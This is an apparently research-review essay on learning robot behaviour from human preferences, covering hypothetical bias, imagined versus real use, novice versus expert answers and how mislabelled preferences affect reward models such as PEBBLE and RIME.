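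In the experiments described earlier, where economists told people exactly what each option was worth to them, paying people for good choices made little difference. This suggests that hypothetical bias has less to do with effort than with the difficulty of predicting one's own priorities. People who say in a survey that they would pay more for organic chicken don't have to give anything up.

Some researchers try to reduce the bias by warning people about it before they answer. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, by Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, reviewed 172 articles that used such warnings and found inconsistent results. Three of the articles concluded that the warnings worked, because people stated lower prices after reading them. But these articles compared only imagined purchases, so they couldn't show whether the lower prices were closer to what people would really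 pay. A study of apples that included real purchases found that the warning significantly reduced the stated value of only one feature and did not completely remove the bias.

When a robot takes a more considerate route, people usually give up time rather than money. It is easier to say in a survey that a robot should wait for pedestrians than to be patient when a delivery is late. If people overstate how much time they would give up, as they do with money, a system trained on their answers will be slower than they want. No study described here has tested this with a robot.

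The health study with the most impressive predictions, *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* by de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues, tested them against another survey answer, not against real choices. It surveyed about 1,200 older people in the Netherlands on flu vaccination and another 1,200 on bowel cancer screening. Each person answered 16 questions about imaginary vaccines or screening programmes and, halfway through, one question that described the actual national programme in the words of the official leaflet. The researchers used the 16 answers to predict the answer to that question.

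Each model's score is the average probability it gave to the option that people went on to choose. The scores below are for people whose questions offered two vaccines or programmes and the option to refuse both.

| Method of prediction | Vaccination | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Same priorities for everybody | 51.5% | 79.9% |
| Priorities that vary with personal characteristics | 81.7% | 87.9% |
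| The same, plus each person's own tendency to refuse | 93.6% | 97.1% |
| Assume that everybody accepts | 61.2% | 92.9% |

The last row is derived from the share of people who accepted, not from the researchers' models. For screening, the best model did only four points better than this crude guess. For vaccination, the best model did 32 points better, which is more impressive, but one of its strongest predictors was whether people had accepted a flu vaccination the year before. A model can predict very well who will accept a vaccine based on who usually does, even if it captures little about how people weigh side effects against protection.

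Both kinds of question were also hypothetical. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues acknowledge this and call their test a minimum requirement, because a method that can't predict an imagined version of a real choice will not predict the real one. A later study, *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2020), compared people's stated choices with whether they got vaccinated. The two disagreed for 49 of 377 people, or 13%.

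This is a good result, and it compares what the same people said and did. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from influences that a description of a vaccine leaves out, such as personal goals, religion and social norms. Questions about robots leave out similar influences. Someone may sincerely prefer a slow, careful robot in a survey, then tell it to hurry when a colleague is waiting for the delivery. Vaccination is also a familiar decision with only two possible answers, so it is probably easier to predict than how close someone will let a robot come.

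### Imagining a machine and using one

In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier compared people who thought about an extra toolbar in PowerPoint with others who used it. The toolbar predicted how the user wanted to highlight a phrase, such as in bold red text. The researchers created 18 situations by varying how many icons the toolbar showed, how many steps its best suggestion saved, and how hard the highlighting was to do by hand.

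The researchers measured how much people valued each situation by asking them to choose between it and a gamble. For example, a person might choose between a system that always shows five icons, the best of which saves two steps, and a system that shows the best possible toolbar 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time. If the person prefers the gamble, the first system is worth less than 0.8 to them on a scale from worst (0) to best (1). The researchers then adjusted the percentages until they had a fairly precise value.

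Thirteen people answered from descriptions and screenshots. Eight others completed ten highlighting tasks with each of the two systems before giving each answer. When the researchers tested all 18 situations together, the average values differed significantly between the groups, and the people who had used the toolbar tended to value its help more. When they tested each situation separately, they found a significant difference in only one, about as many as would be expected by chance.

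Hui and Boutilier suggest that people who only imagine a repetitive task underestimate how much a shortcut is worth. This is plausible, but the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. Using the toolbar took two hours over two sessions, compared with 30 minutes for the imagined version, and people became tired. A shortcut is worth more to someone who is tired from highlighting phrases. The people who imagined the toolbar also had to imagine the gamble, so they may have struggled with the percentages as well as the software. The researchers believe the answers based on use are closer to people's true preferences, but say their experiment can't prove it.

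They also tested two quicker methods, again with different people. Nine people had a short training session with the toolbar and then answered from descriptions. They tended to value the toolbar less than people who had never used it, so their answers were further from those of people who had used it throughout. The researchers attribute this to the session being long enough for people to notice the effort of searching through icons but too short for them to appreciate the savings. Eight more people had the same training and then answered their first five questions by using the toolbar. Their later answers were closer to those of the experienced group, and the whole process took an hour. These groups are too small to settle anything, but the results give some reason to doubt that a quick demonstration of a robot will always make people's answers more realistic.

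*Imagination vs. Reality* (Wzietek, Siebert and Roesler, 2024) also used different people for the imagined and real versions. The researchers asked 63 people on a university campus to imagine a robot serving them ice cream and to answer questions. They asked the same questions of 65 customers who had just bought ice cream from a robot, an industrial arm behind glass, at a café in Sweden.

| | Imagined the café | Had just visited it |
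|---|---|---|
| Preferred the robot that looked like an industrial arm | 46 of 63 (73%) | 46 of 65 (71%) |
| Preferred a human server to a robot | 45 of 63 (71%) | 29 of 65 (45%) |
| Average excitement about seeing robots (0–100) | 73 | 83 |
| Average age | 25 | 37 |

The two groups agreed about what the robot should look like, with most people in each choosing a picture of an industrial arm over pictures of two more humanlike robots. They disagreed about whether they wanted a robot at all. Meeting the robot may have made people more willing to have one, since many of those who only imagined the café mentioned that human service makes for a better experience.

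But people who choose to visit a robot café are likely to be keener on robots than people walking across a campus. The researchers also interviewed the customers right outside the café, where some may have felt they should be polite about it. And the effect might not last. Most of the customers were there for the first time, and their excitement about robots averaged 87, compared with 68 for returning customers. Wzietek and colleagues recommend questioning the same people before and after they meet the robot, which would remove most of these doubts.

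*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the driving-style study that Bıyık cites, did follow the same people but made a different comparison. Fifteen students drove a simulated car through traffic, then on a later day rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

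The students generally preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they thought was theirs, with a correlation of 0.86 between the defensiveness of the two. But the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40. Depending on the driving task, between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style. One student complained that a car left more room than they would have, when the car was copying their own driving.

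If a questionnaire asked these students whether a car should drive the way they do, many would presumably say yes. The answer would be sincere, and a car that took it literally would still drive too aggressively for them. People seem to know what they like when they experience it, but can be wrong about how to describe it. (It is also possible that the students liked a style first and then assumed it must be theirs, in which case the 0.86 says little about wanting a car that drives like oneself.)

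The gap varied by task. The preference for more defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one task the average student preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own. The study shows that being a passenger changes what people want, but because it used a simulator that didn't move, it doesn't show whether people who judge a simulated ride would feel the same in a real car.

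### Direction, ranking and exact trade-offs

The direction of a preference, such as wanting fewer side effects or fewer close passes, is the most dependable part of an answer. Nine in ten of the Australians avoided the dominated medicine, and the chatbot raters seldom reversed the order of two requests when one was clearly worse. This evidence comes from repeated or reworded questions, not real encounters, but living with a robot seems unlikely to make most people want more close passes.

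Rankings hold up less well. In the ice-cream study, people ranked three robot designs almost the same way whether they had imagined the café or visited it, but their ranking of robots and humans differed. One possible reason is that a picture shows a robot's appearance quite fully but shows little of what the service is like. If so, imagined rankings should be most reliable when people can see the differences between the options in the question. Rankings of options that are close in value can easily change, whatever the question shows.

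The exact trade-off rate is the least dependable. Suppose that, when asked, a person says a close pass is as bad as three minutes of delay, but in daily life they would accept only half that delay to avoid one. The scores for the three delivery routes would change as follows:

| Route | Minutes | Close passes | Score from imagined answers | Score in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | −13 | −11.5 |
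| B | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| C | 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 |

Route C is best in both columns, so a robot that can take it will please this person even though the trade-off rate is wrong by a factor of two. If route C is closed, the robot will take route B, although the person prefers route A. The person loses only half a point each time, but the same rate would also make the robot accept much longer detours elsewhere, where the loss could be much larger.

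Engineers can't fix this by halving every stated weight, because the factor of two comes from studies of money, and people may misjudge machines in the opposite direction. People who only imagined PowerPoint's toolbar seemed to undervalue it, and those who only imagined the ice-cream robot were less keen on it than its customers were. To learn the size and direction of the correction, researchers need to ask the same people before and after they have lived with a robot.

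## How do novices and experts differ?

People might answer more accurately if they have lived with a robot, or have spent years building robots or doing the job that the robot will take over. In the few studies that compare novices with experts, the two groups get similar results on average. Novices vary more among themselves, settle for a result sooner, and ask more about the basic facts of what the robot did. No study appears to have given both groups the same hypothetical trade-offs about a robot and counted how many answers each got wrong. The existing comparisons use other measures, such as how well a robot performs after learning from each group.

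### First-time and returning users of a route planner

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, came closest to a direct test. They asked 31 people to guide a transport robot around a simulated factory based on a real one. Each participant made between 10 and 38 rules by drawing roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map. They then answered up to 20 preference questions, each showing two routes between the same two places, how long each route would take, and which restrictions it would break. Participants therefore had to decide how much delay they would accept to follow a rule.

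The system expresses the importance of a rule as a length of time. Suppose cutting through an area the person wanted to avoid takes 60 seconds and going around it takes 90. Keeping the robot out of that area is worth at most 30 seconds to them if they choose the shortcut, and at least 30 if they choose the detour. The system treats every answer as correct and permanently rules out all values that conflict with it. This left no possible values for four of the 31 participants, because their answers about different routes contradicted each other under the system's simple scoring rule.

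Ten participants had used the system once before, for example in a pilot study, and the other 21 had never used it. The comparison is therefore about slight experience with the questioning system, not expertise in robotics or factory work. Even the novices were unusual, since 24 of the 31 participants belonged to a university's engineering faculty. Only six reported a background in robot motion or urban planning, and the researchers planned to recruit more factory workers for a later study.

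Wilde and colleagues measured how much each user's rules slowed the robot down. Averaged over all users, a trip that would take 10 minutes without any rules took about 18 minutes under the original rules and 15.5 minutes after users answered the questions. The typical first-time user and the typical returning user started with rules that slowed the robot by about the same amount, but some first-time users' rules slowed it far more. After the questions, the two groups were much more alike, and the robot's speed had increased significantly more for first-time users.

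This doesn't mean that first-time users answered the questions better. They had more room to improve, because the system starts by treating every rule as unbreakable and then relaxes some of them based on the answers. Across all 31 people, those with the slowest routes at the start improved the most (correlation 0.88). A faster route also doesn't show that someone answered accurately, because a person who wants robots kept well away from a busy walkway may be happy with a slow one. The study had no independent record of what each person wanted.

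First-time and returning users differed less in their choices than in their rules. Participants accepted the alternative to the current route in 44% of questions, and first-time users did so only slightly more often than returning users. First-time users who had made more rules were also more willing for the robot to deviate from them. The researchers found no such link among returning users, and concluded that these users understood the effects of their rules better and wrote them more carefully.

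That is plausible, but ten people are too few to show that a correlation has disappeared. In a group that small, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. The returning users were also not assigned to that group, so they may have been keener or better informed to begin with.

Other evidence from the study does suggest that people have trouble foreseeing the effects of their rules. Almost half of the participants said they wanted to change their rules once they were comparing routes. If the main problem is foresight, a single earlier session could help a lot, because people would see what happens when a robot follows their instructions literally.

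### Lay people and engineers judging a robot's progress

In other robot studies, the experts had technical training and the questions did not concern personal priorities. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns by exploring and occasionally asks people which of two situations is closer to a goal. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to get from one room to another through two rooms in between. Four groups supplied the answers, each for a separate training run.

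| Who answered | Answers | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| 66 online workers | 445 | 7 |
| 29 people from a university mailing list, mostly experts in computer science or robotics | 752 | 26 |
| One lay person | 327 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project and its algorithm well | 341 | 341 |

The agent learned the task from all four groups, and Balsells and colleagues concluded that using non-experts did not make its performance worse. This is useful to anyone building such a system, but it provides little evidence about accuracy, because they compared how often the agent succeeded, not how many answers were right.

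The system can also tolerate many wrong answers. It uses people's answers to choose places for the agent to visit on the way to the goal, with probability proportional to exp(−d), where d is a place's estimated distance from the goal. If the choice is between two places with estimated distances of 1 and 2, the agent heads for the first 73% of the time. If mistaken answers reversed the two estimates, it would still head for the better place 27% of the time. Wherever it ends up, it learns how to get there again. Bad answers can therefore waste a lot of the agent's time without teaching it that the wrong room is the goal. A system that used the same answers as a reward function would have less protection against mistakes.

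The single lay person is especially weak evidence about lay people in general. The researchers excluded 12 of the 78 online workers (15%) for doing badly on control questions with known answers or leaving some questions blank. If 15% of lay people could not answer such questions usefully, a researcher who tested only one person would miss this 85% of the time. The lay person the researchers chose was an acquaintance, who may have been more conscientious than a stranger. After 327 answers, this person still knew nothing about robotics but was no longer a novice with the questioning system.

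The online workers provide better evidence, because there were many of them and each answered only a few questions. But they had all passed the control questions and held the recruitment platform's qualification for reliable workers, so the experiment shows only that screened lay people can do this job, not that anyone can.

An earlier version of the system gave a similar result with a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding door, a microwave and a cabinet in a kitchen. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) recruited 109 acquaintances of the project's collaborators. Each spent about two minutes looking at pairs of images and choosing the one in which the robot was closer to opening all three. Training on their 2,678 answers worked better than training on 1,670 answers from four annotators.

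The larger group gave 60% more answers, which could explain the improvement without any difference in quality. The volunteers had also watched a video of the robot succeeding and seen worked examples, so they knew what the finished task looked like, which is the sort of knowledge an expert would otherwise bring.

In both experiments, people answered questions about progress towards a fixed goal, and nobody had to decide whether reaching it was worth a side effect such as scaring a cat. In the four rooms, a position just behind a wall can look close to the goal but be a long walk away, which anyone who notices the wall can work out.

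### Stopping sooner and asking different questions

Novices and experts may reach the same result in different ways. In *The Impact of Expertise In the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023), 60 people worked with software that improves its output based on their rankings. Twenty worked on text summaries, 20 on the colours of a photograph, and 20 on simplifying a three-dimensional model. These tasks didn't involve robots, but a robot might learn someone's preferences in a similar way.

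In each round, participants saw four versions and sorted them into five levels from "excellent" to "terrible", with a separate box for "I don't know". The software used the ranking to produce four new versions, and participants stopped when they were satisfied. For photographs, it adjusted the brightness, contrast, saturation and colour temperature. The researchers expected people with more expertise to get better results and be happier with them.

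Novices reached the same quality as experienced participants, stopped after fewer rounds and were significantly more satisfied. Ou and colleagues connect this with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for stopping a search once a result is good enough. People with more expertise may keep searching for the best result, perhaps because they judge results by more criteria.

The researchers ranked the participants in each task by their years of experience with that type of task and divided them into novice, intermediate and experienced groups of only six or seven people each. Expertise was therefore relative to the other participants, and someone in the "experienced" group was not necessarily a professional.

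The quality scores are also limited because they come from formulas, such as one that measures how far a simplified model departs from the original shape. Experienced modellers may have been dissatisfied because of flaws that the formulas don't measure, in which case the novices' results were worse in a way that only experts could see. Or the experts may have spent extra rounds looking for improvements that didn't exist.

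Final quality is not a very sensitive test of expertise. In their presentation of the study, Ou and colleagues point out that even random feedback would lead the software to an excellent result, given unlimited rounds. Balsells and colleagues' exploring agent has the same property, so both studies could miss a real difference in the quality of people's answers. The time needed to reach a result should depend more on who is answering.

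The study also found that experienced participants expressed their preferences more explicitly, by making more use of ties and the "I don't know" box. The researchers interpret this as a clearer statement of what they could and couldn't judge. A questionnaire that forces everyone to choose between two clips would lose this information. It might also make experts look less consistent than they are, because they would have to guess on pairs they would rather call equal. Asking novices and experienced participants for their own impressions would not reveal the difference, since both groups thought they had given the software clear feedback.

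A novice may have good reason to stop early. Someone content with the third route a delivery robot proposes may not find it worth the time to look at ten more. But the system should not infer that the third route is their favourite of all possible routes, since they may never have seen a better one.

Novices also want different information about robots than more experienced people do. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, 2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework, collected 1,893 questions that participants would want to ask the robot, and sorted them into 12 categories. The researchers then compared the questions from the 76 people who rated their experience with robots between 1 and 3 out of 7 with those from the 24 who rated it higher.

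| Share of each group's questions | Less experience | More experience |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot did and how | 23.3% | 15.7% |
| The state of the home | 9.8% | 3.1% |

More experienced people asked a larger share of their questions about how the robot made decisions and what could go wrong, such as what would happen if it dropped a piece of clothing. The gap for questions about what could go wrong was 4.6 percentage points. Other questions were about what the robot did, such as whether it had switched off the washing machine.

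These differences are small for any one person. Each participant contributed about 19 questions, so 7.6 percentage points is between one and two questions. Wachowiak and colleagues did not report a significance test for the differences between the groups. Few people in either group were experts, as only four of the 100 had ever programmed a robot and a third had interacted with one.

If the pattern holds, novices answering preference questions may be missing facts that more experienced people take for granted, and the usual format doesn't let them ask. Someone comparing two clips of a robot cooking can't find out whether the chicken was cooked through, and may choose the clip with the neater plate. More experienced people might be better at imagining what happens after the clip ends, which matters a lot if they judge the robot's decisions by their consequences.

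The format also affects what people need to know. Questions about what the robot did made up 36% of questions about written reports and 16% of questions about videos, which already show much of the detail. An apparent lack of expertise can therefore be partly due to missing information in the question.

### Why experience might help

Experience can improve someone's skill without changing what they want, and the two are easy to confuse. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) tries to infer both skill and preferences from how people steer a robot by remote control. Two users seemed to care most about reaching the goal quickly, yet they drove the longest routes in the study. A robot that copied their driving would have given them the opposite of what they apparently wanted.

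The system could not determine from another user's driving alone which of two explanations was correct. The user might have been a skilled driver who didn't care about using roads, or an unskilled driver who didn't care about staying out of restricted areas.

Preference questions don't require steering skill, so they should help novices more than experts. Somers's thesis, *Efficiently Learning Human Preferences for Robot Autonomy*, describes two ways to learn how an operator wants a robot to carry out a mission, such as monitoring a lake. The operator either makes small improvements to the robot's draft plans or rates and ranks finished plans. To improve a plan, people have to know what a better one would look like, but to rank plans they only have to recognise it.

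But recognising a better plan still takes some knowledge. One way experience could supply it is by teaching people what is normal for a robot. In Lyu and colleagues' study of a can-moving robot, one participant treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure until he saw the robot pick one up. An engineer who had worked with the arm would probably have known it could do this, and so would have judged every clip by the same standard.

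Experience could also help people notice more. Most participants in that study missed power use, which the videos didn't show directly. Someone who knows which joints use the most power could have estimated it from the movement. But the estimate may not improve the answer if someone else is going to live with the robot. An engineer may penalise a movement that strains the motors, while the owner only cares that the can doesn't fall.

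Experience may also make people's preferences more stable. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) found that when people encounter an unfamiliar type of product, making choices and putting effort into them helps their preferences stabilize. Practice with preference questions might do the same for preferences about robots. If so, people's later answers should be more consistent than their first ones, even if they never encounter the robot.

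The best-known evidence from a real market comes from *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003). List randomly gave people at a sports memorabilia show one of two items of similar value, then offered to swap it for the other. If owning something doesn't change how much people like it, about half should swap. Inexperienced people mostly kept what they had been given, but experienced traders showed little bias toward keeping theirs.

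Unlike most robot users, traders make the same kind of decision many times and soon find out if they have made a bad deal. Somebody who answers 50 questions about imaginary delivery robots gets practice but no feedback. They may become quicker and more consistent but still misjudge how annoying it would be for a robot to pass close to them.

Schläpfer and Fischhoff (2012) found that familiarity partly predicts the size of hypothetical bias. The familiarity that matters is probably familiarity with the situation and the decision. A roboticist who has never had a robot in the kitchen may be almost as bad as anyone else at predicting whether its noise will become unbearable by the second week.

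In the basic choice model, people who answer more consistently have a higher β, and people with different priorities have different weights. Experience could change either. Suppose a resident minds a close pass by the delivery robot as much as three minutes of delay and answers with β = 1, while an engineer minds it only as much as one minute and answers with β = 2. As before, route A takes 10 minutes with one close pass, and route B takes 12 minutes with none.

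The resident picks B, which suits the resident better, 73% of the time. The engineer picks A, which suits the engineer better, 88% of the time. If a researcher scored the resident against the engineer's answers, the resident would appear to be right only about a third of the time. The engineer is more consistent, but most of the resident's apparent errors come from different priorities.

### Experts disagree with each other

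Experts can disagree sharply even about questions in their own field, so a researcher cannot assume that a panel of experts will provide a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), psychiatrists rated chatbots' replies using the same instructions. They agreed poorly, and least of all on replies about suicide and self-harm, where a reliable standard would matter most.

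Interviews with the psychiatrists suggested that they had different ideas of good care. One expert might prioritize preventing immediate harm, and another keeping the person engaged in the conversation. Averaging their ratings would produce a compromise that neither recommends. Asking more psychiatrists would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

The same could easily happen with robots. A safety engineer might want a hospital robot to stop whenever someone comes near, while a logistics manager might want it to slow down and keep moving so that medicines arrive on time. Both know more than a visitor about what the robot can do, but they disagree about how much delay is acceptable, and their training doesn't settle that.

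Some disagreements are about what another person meant. When a second person re-sorted 96 of the questions in Wachowiak and colleagues' collection, the two annotators chose the same category for 79% of them, even though they had written definitions. One participant had asked whether the robot was able to tell them if they were low on forks, which could be a question about the robot's abilities or about the forks. The researchers say that only the person who asked could resolve such cases.

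A roboticist who reviews a household's answers may similarly mark one as a mistake because they don't know the good reason behind it. If the household prefers the robot to take the longer route past the sofa, the roboticist can check whether the robot would fit through the gap. But the household may want to keep the robot away from a nervous dog, which the floor plan doesn't show.

In *Uni-RLHF*, screened workers agreed almost perfectly with experts, which is good evidence that the workers understood the labelling standard. It is evidence that they answered correctly only if the experts' standard was the one the car should follow.

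### Fact, prediction and value

Three kinds of judgement go into a preference answer. The first is factual, such as whether the robot passed within half a metre of somebody, and a measurement can settle it. The second is a prediction, such as whether the robot will pass that close to people if it takes the same corridor at noon, and it requires knowledge of the corridor, the robot or both. The third is a value judgement, such as how many extra minutes the robot should take to avoid passing that close, and the people who will wait for the delivery or share the corridor have the best claim to make it.

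A question that looks like one of these can also depend on another. For example, answering "How much will I mind this robot in a month?" requires a prediction as well as a value judgment. The person answering has the final say on how much a month of irritation matters to them, but someone who already lives with a similar robot may predict the irritation better. Similarly, many of the students who judged driving styles in Basu and colleagues' study were wrong about which style was their own but could still say which ride they liked.

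The separation helps explain why novices did fairly well in the robot studies above. Balsells and colleagues fixed the goal in advance, so their participants had no values to weigh and only had to judge which situation was closer to it. By contrast, Wilde and colleagues' interface displayed each route's duration and highlighted the restrictions it broke, leaving participants to decide whether the time saved was worth breaking them. Novices in neither study had to work out the facts, predict the consequences and weigh them all at once, as people often must when comparing two unlabelled clips.

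An ordinary preference question gives the system an answer but no record of which judgement produced it. Suppose a resident and an engineer both choose between the delivery routes for a busy time of day. The robot will pass close to people twice on route A and never on route B. The engineer knows this, but the resident expects no close passes on either route. The resident minds each close pass as much as three minutes of delay, and the engineer as much as half a minute. Both answer with β = 1.

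| Whose prediction and priorities | Score for A (10 minutes) | Score for B (12 minutes) | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's prediction, resident's priorities | −10 | −12 | A, 88% of the time |
| Engineer's prediction, engineer's priorities | −11 | −12 | A, 73% of the time |
| Engineer's prediction, resident's priorities | −16 | −12 | B, 98% of the time |

The expert and the novice usually both choose route A here, which is the wrong route for this resident. The resident knows what matters to them but mispredicts what the robot will do. The engineer predicts the robot's behavior correctly but judges it by priorities that aren't the resident's. If a system assumed that both knew about the close passes, it would infer that neither minds them much, and the resident would soon have to step out of the robot's way twice a trip.

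## What happens to a system trained on novice answers?

Random mistakes slow training because the system needs more answers to learn the same thing. Mistakes that most people share do more harm, because they end up in the learned reward function and extra answers only reinforce them. Several methods can tolerate wrong answers, and some do very well in tests, though the mistakes in those tests were mostly simulated. Many of these methods identify a wrong answer by its disagreement with other answers, so they can't catch a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

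### From a wrong answer to a wrong route

The system first adjusts the weights in its reward function to fit people's answers, and the robot then picks the behaviour that scores best under those weights. Either step can reduce the effect of a wrong answer. In the earlier delivery example, mistakes about close passes matter only when route C is closed and the robot must choose between A (10 minutes, one close pass) and B (12 minutes, none). B is then better for anyone who minds a close pass more than two minutes of delay.

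Suppose each person picks the better of two routes 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of five people will be right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98%. Training doesn't require an actual vote, because the choice model combines evidence across different questions in much the same way. Combining answers helps least when the two routes are almost equally good, though mistakes there also do the least harm. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority of five is right only about 59% of the time.

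Now suppose everyone minds a close pass as much as three minutes of delay, but the clips make close passes look harmless, so everyone answers as if a pass were only as bad as one minute of delay.

| Route | Score by people's real priorities | Score implied by their answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | −13 | −11 |
| B | −12 | −12 |

With β = 1, 73% of the answers will favour route A. Voting makes this worse, because the majority of five people will favour A 88% of the time. After ten typical answers (seven for A and three for B), a system that started with equal probabilities for the two weightings would give the wrong one a probability of 98%. After 100 typical answers, that probability would be almost 100%.

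The robot then takes route A, which leaves people one point worse off per trip. The loss could be larger on other trips, because the robot will make any close pass that saves it more than a minute. A shortcut that saves 61 seconds, for example, leaves people almost two points worse off.

### Consistent people count for more

As explained earlier, choices reveal only β multiplied by the weights. People who lose one point per minute and three per close pass will therefore appear to lose 0.5 and 1.5 if they answer less carefully, with β = 0.5 instead of 1. A close pass is still worth three minutes, so the robot chooses the same routes. A group that is equally careless on every question therefore does no lasting harm. (The smaller numbers could matter if an engineer adds the learned reward to something with a fixed scale, such as a penalty for using the battery.)

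Pooling people with different priorities is riskier. Suppose there are equal numbers of residents, who mind a close pass as much as three extra minutes, and engineers, who mind it as much as one. If both groups are equally consistent (β = 1), 73% of residents choose route B and 73% of engineers choose route A, so the pooled answers split evenly. If the engineers are more consistent (β = 2), 88% of them choose A. The pooled answers then favour A by 57% to 43%, and the robot takes the engineers' route, although they have no better claim to decide. If novices are generally less consistent than experts, pooling will tilt a robot towards the experts' priorities without anybody having chosen that.

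Giving each person one vote avoids this. Ji and Chen's *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) used recordings of 50 people rating the behaviour of simulated agents as the agents learned bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each person, had all 50 models vote on pairs of clips, and trained a final model on the vote shares. Each model votes only on which clip is better, or casts half a vote if the two are nearly equal, so a person with unusually large reward gaps gains little extra influence.

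Agents trained on the votes did better than agents that each learned from one person's model. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, they also beat agents trained on a single model of everybody's pooled data, though pooling did better at bowling. Ji and Chen attribute the weakness of pooling to conflicting labels on similar behaviour. Voting by all 50 people worked about as well as voting by the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests, whereas the other methods did worse with the full group. This is good evidence from real people that having many respondents can make up for weak individual ones. But the games had obvious goals, such as finding the treasure, so there was little that the whole group could get wrong.

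Even random mistakes can distort priorities if they are more common on some questions than on others. Suppose people read the minutes as printed numbers but have to spot close passes in a clip. They might answer questions about time with β = 1 and questions about close passes with β = 0.5. If two routes were equally long and one had a close pass, they would avoid the pass 82% of the time instead of 95%. A system that assumes β = 1 throughout would estimate that a close pass is worth only 1.5 minutes, and the robot would again take route A. More answers of the same kind won't correct the learned weights, because their error is systematic even though the individual mistakes are random.

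### Tests with simulated mistakes

Until about 2021, engineers usually tested preference learning with a program that never made mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote programs with one flaw each. One flipped 10% of its answers, another chose at random with probabilities set by the usual formula with β = 1, and a third gave more weight to the end of each clip. Others either skipped pairs in which both clips were poor or declared ties when the clips were about equally good. The researchers used the answers to train a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and two robot arms.

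Both of the leading methods they tested often did badly with the programs that gave wrong answers. The methods coped well with skipped questions and ties, and on the four-legged robot, allowing these was more useful than forcing a choice on every pair. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, put the performance loss from 10% wrong answers at 20% for PEBBLE, the better of the two methods.

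Flipping 10% of answers at random makes errors as common on easy questions as on hard ones. Someone with β = 1 would choose route A over route C only 2% of the time, so a system that assumes β = 1 treats that answer as strong evidence. A program that flips answers makes this mistake 10% of the time. Five independent labellers could reduce the error rate from 10% to under 1% by majority vote, but this requires five times as many answers, and these methods normally collect only one answer per question.

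Newer methods do much better. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of PEBBLE that checks labels as it learns. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. During training, the reward model assigns each label a probability. The system sets aside labels whose probability is too low and reverses those below one in 1,000. These probabilities are unreliable when the model is untrained, so the researchers also pre-train it before the first question.

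RIME was tested on programs that flipped up to 30% of their answers. The walker's score is its total reward, which was about 960 when all the answers were correct. The robot arm's score is how often it pressed a button.

| Wrong labels | Walker, 500 labels | Walker, 1,000 labels | Arm, 10,000 labels | Arm, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 806 | 894 | 92% | 93% |
| 30% | 493 | 741 | 39% | 80% |

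Doubling the number of labels recovered much of the performance lost to random errors. It did not make up for a weaker method, since PEBBLE, with the larger number of labels and 30% of them wrong, scored only 431 on the walker and 22% on the button.

Cheng and colleagues then tried RIME with five students who studied unrelated subjects and knew nothing about robotics. The students heard only that the goal was to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. RIME learned from 100 of their labels, nearly 40% of which contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. It still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

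This result would be very surprising if those labels had been wrong at random, because in the simulations a 30% error rate cut the walker's score almost in half even with 500 labels, though the tasks differ. Many of the students' "errors" probably fell on pairs of nearly equal clips or reflected a different idea of what a good backflip looks like. The result is encouraging for novices, but it comes from five people and one task.

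### Mistakes with a pattern

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people make more mistakes on some pairs of clips than on others, such as when the clips look alike or a small detail decides between them. They trained RIME on simulated answers, keeping the number of mistakes the same but changing which pairs were labeled wrongly. The table gives the average final score when 30% of the labels were wrong.

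| Where the mistakes fell | Walker | Running cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On pairs the reward model was least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On pairs chosen by both criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned mistakes did more damage than random ones for the cheetah and the four-legged robot, but not for the walker. Each figure averages only five runs, and scores often varied by more than 100 points between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. With random mistakes, the walker scored about half of what Cheng and colleagues had reported at the same error rate.

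Mistakes on similar clips can be fairly harmless, because similar clips usually deserve similar rewards. Mistakes on pairs the reward model is unsure about are harder to catch, because RIME flags labels that contradict the model's confident predictions.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that aren't designed to handle wrong labels, including PEBBLE. RIME came first in 6% of the cheetah tests, 37% of the walker tests and 44% of the four-legged tests. A method no better than the other three would come first about 25% of the time, so RIME had an advantage on the walker and the four-legged robot but was a poor choice for the cheetah.

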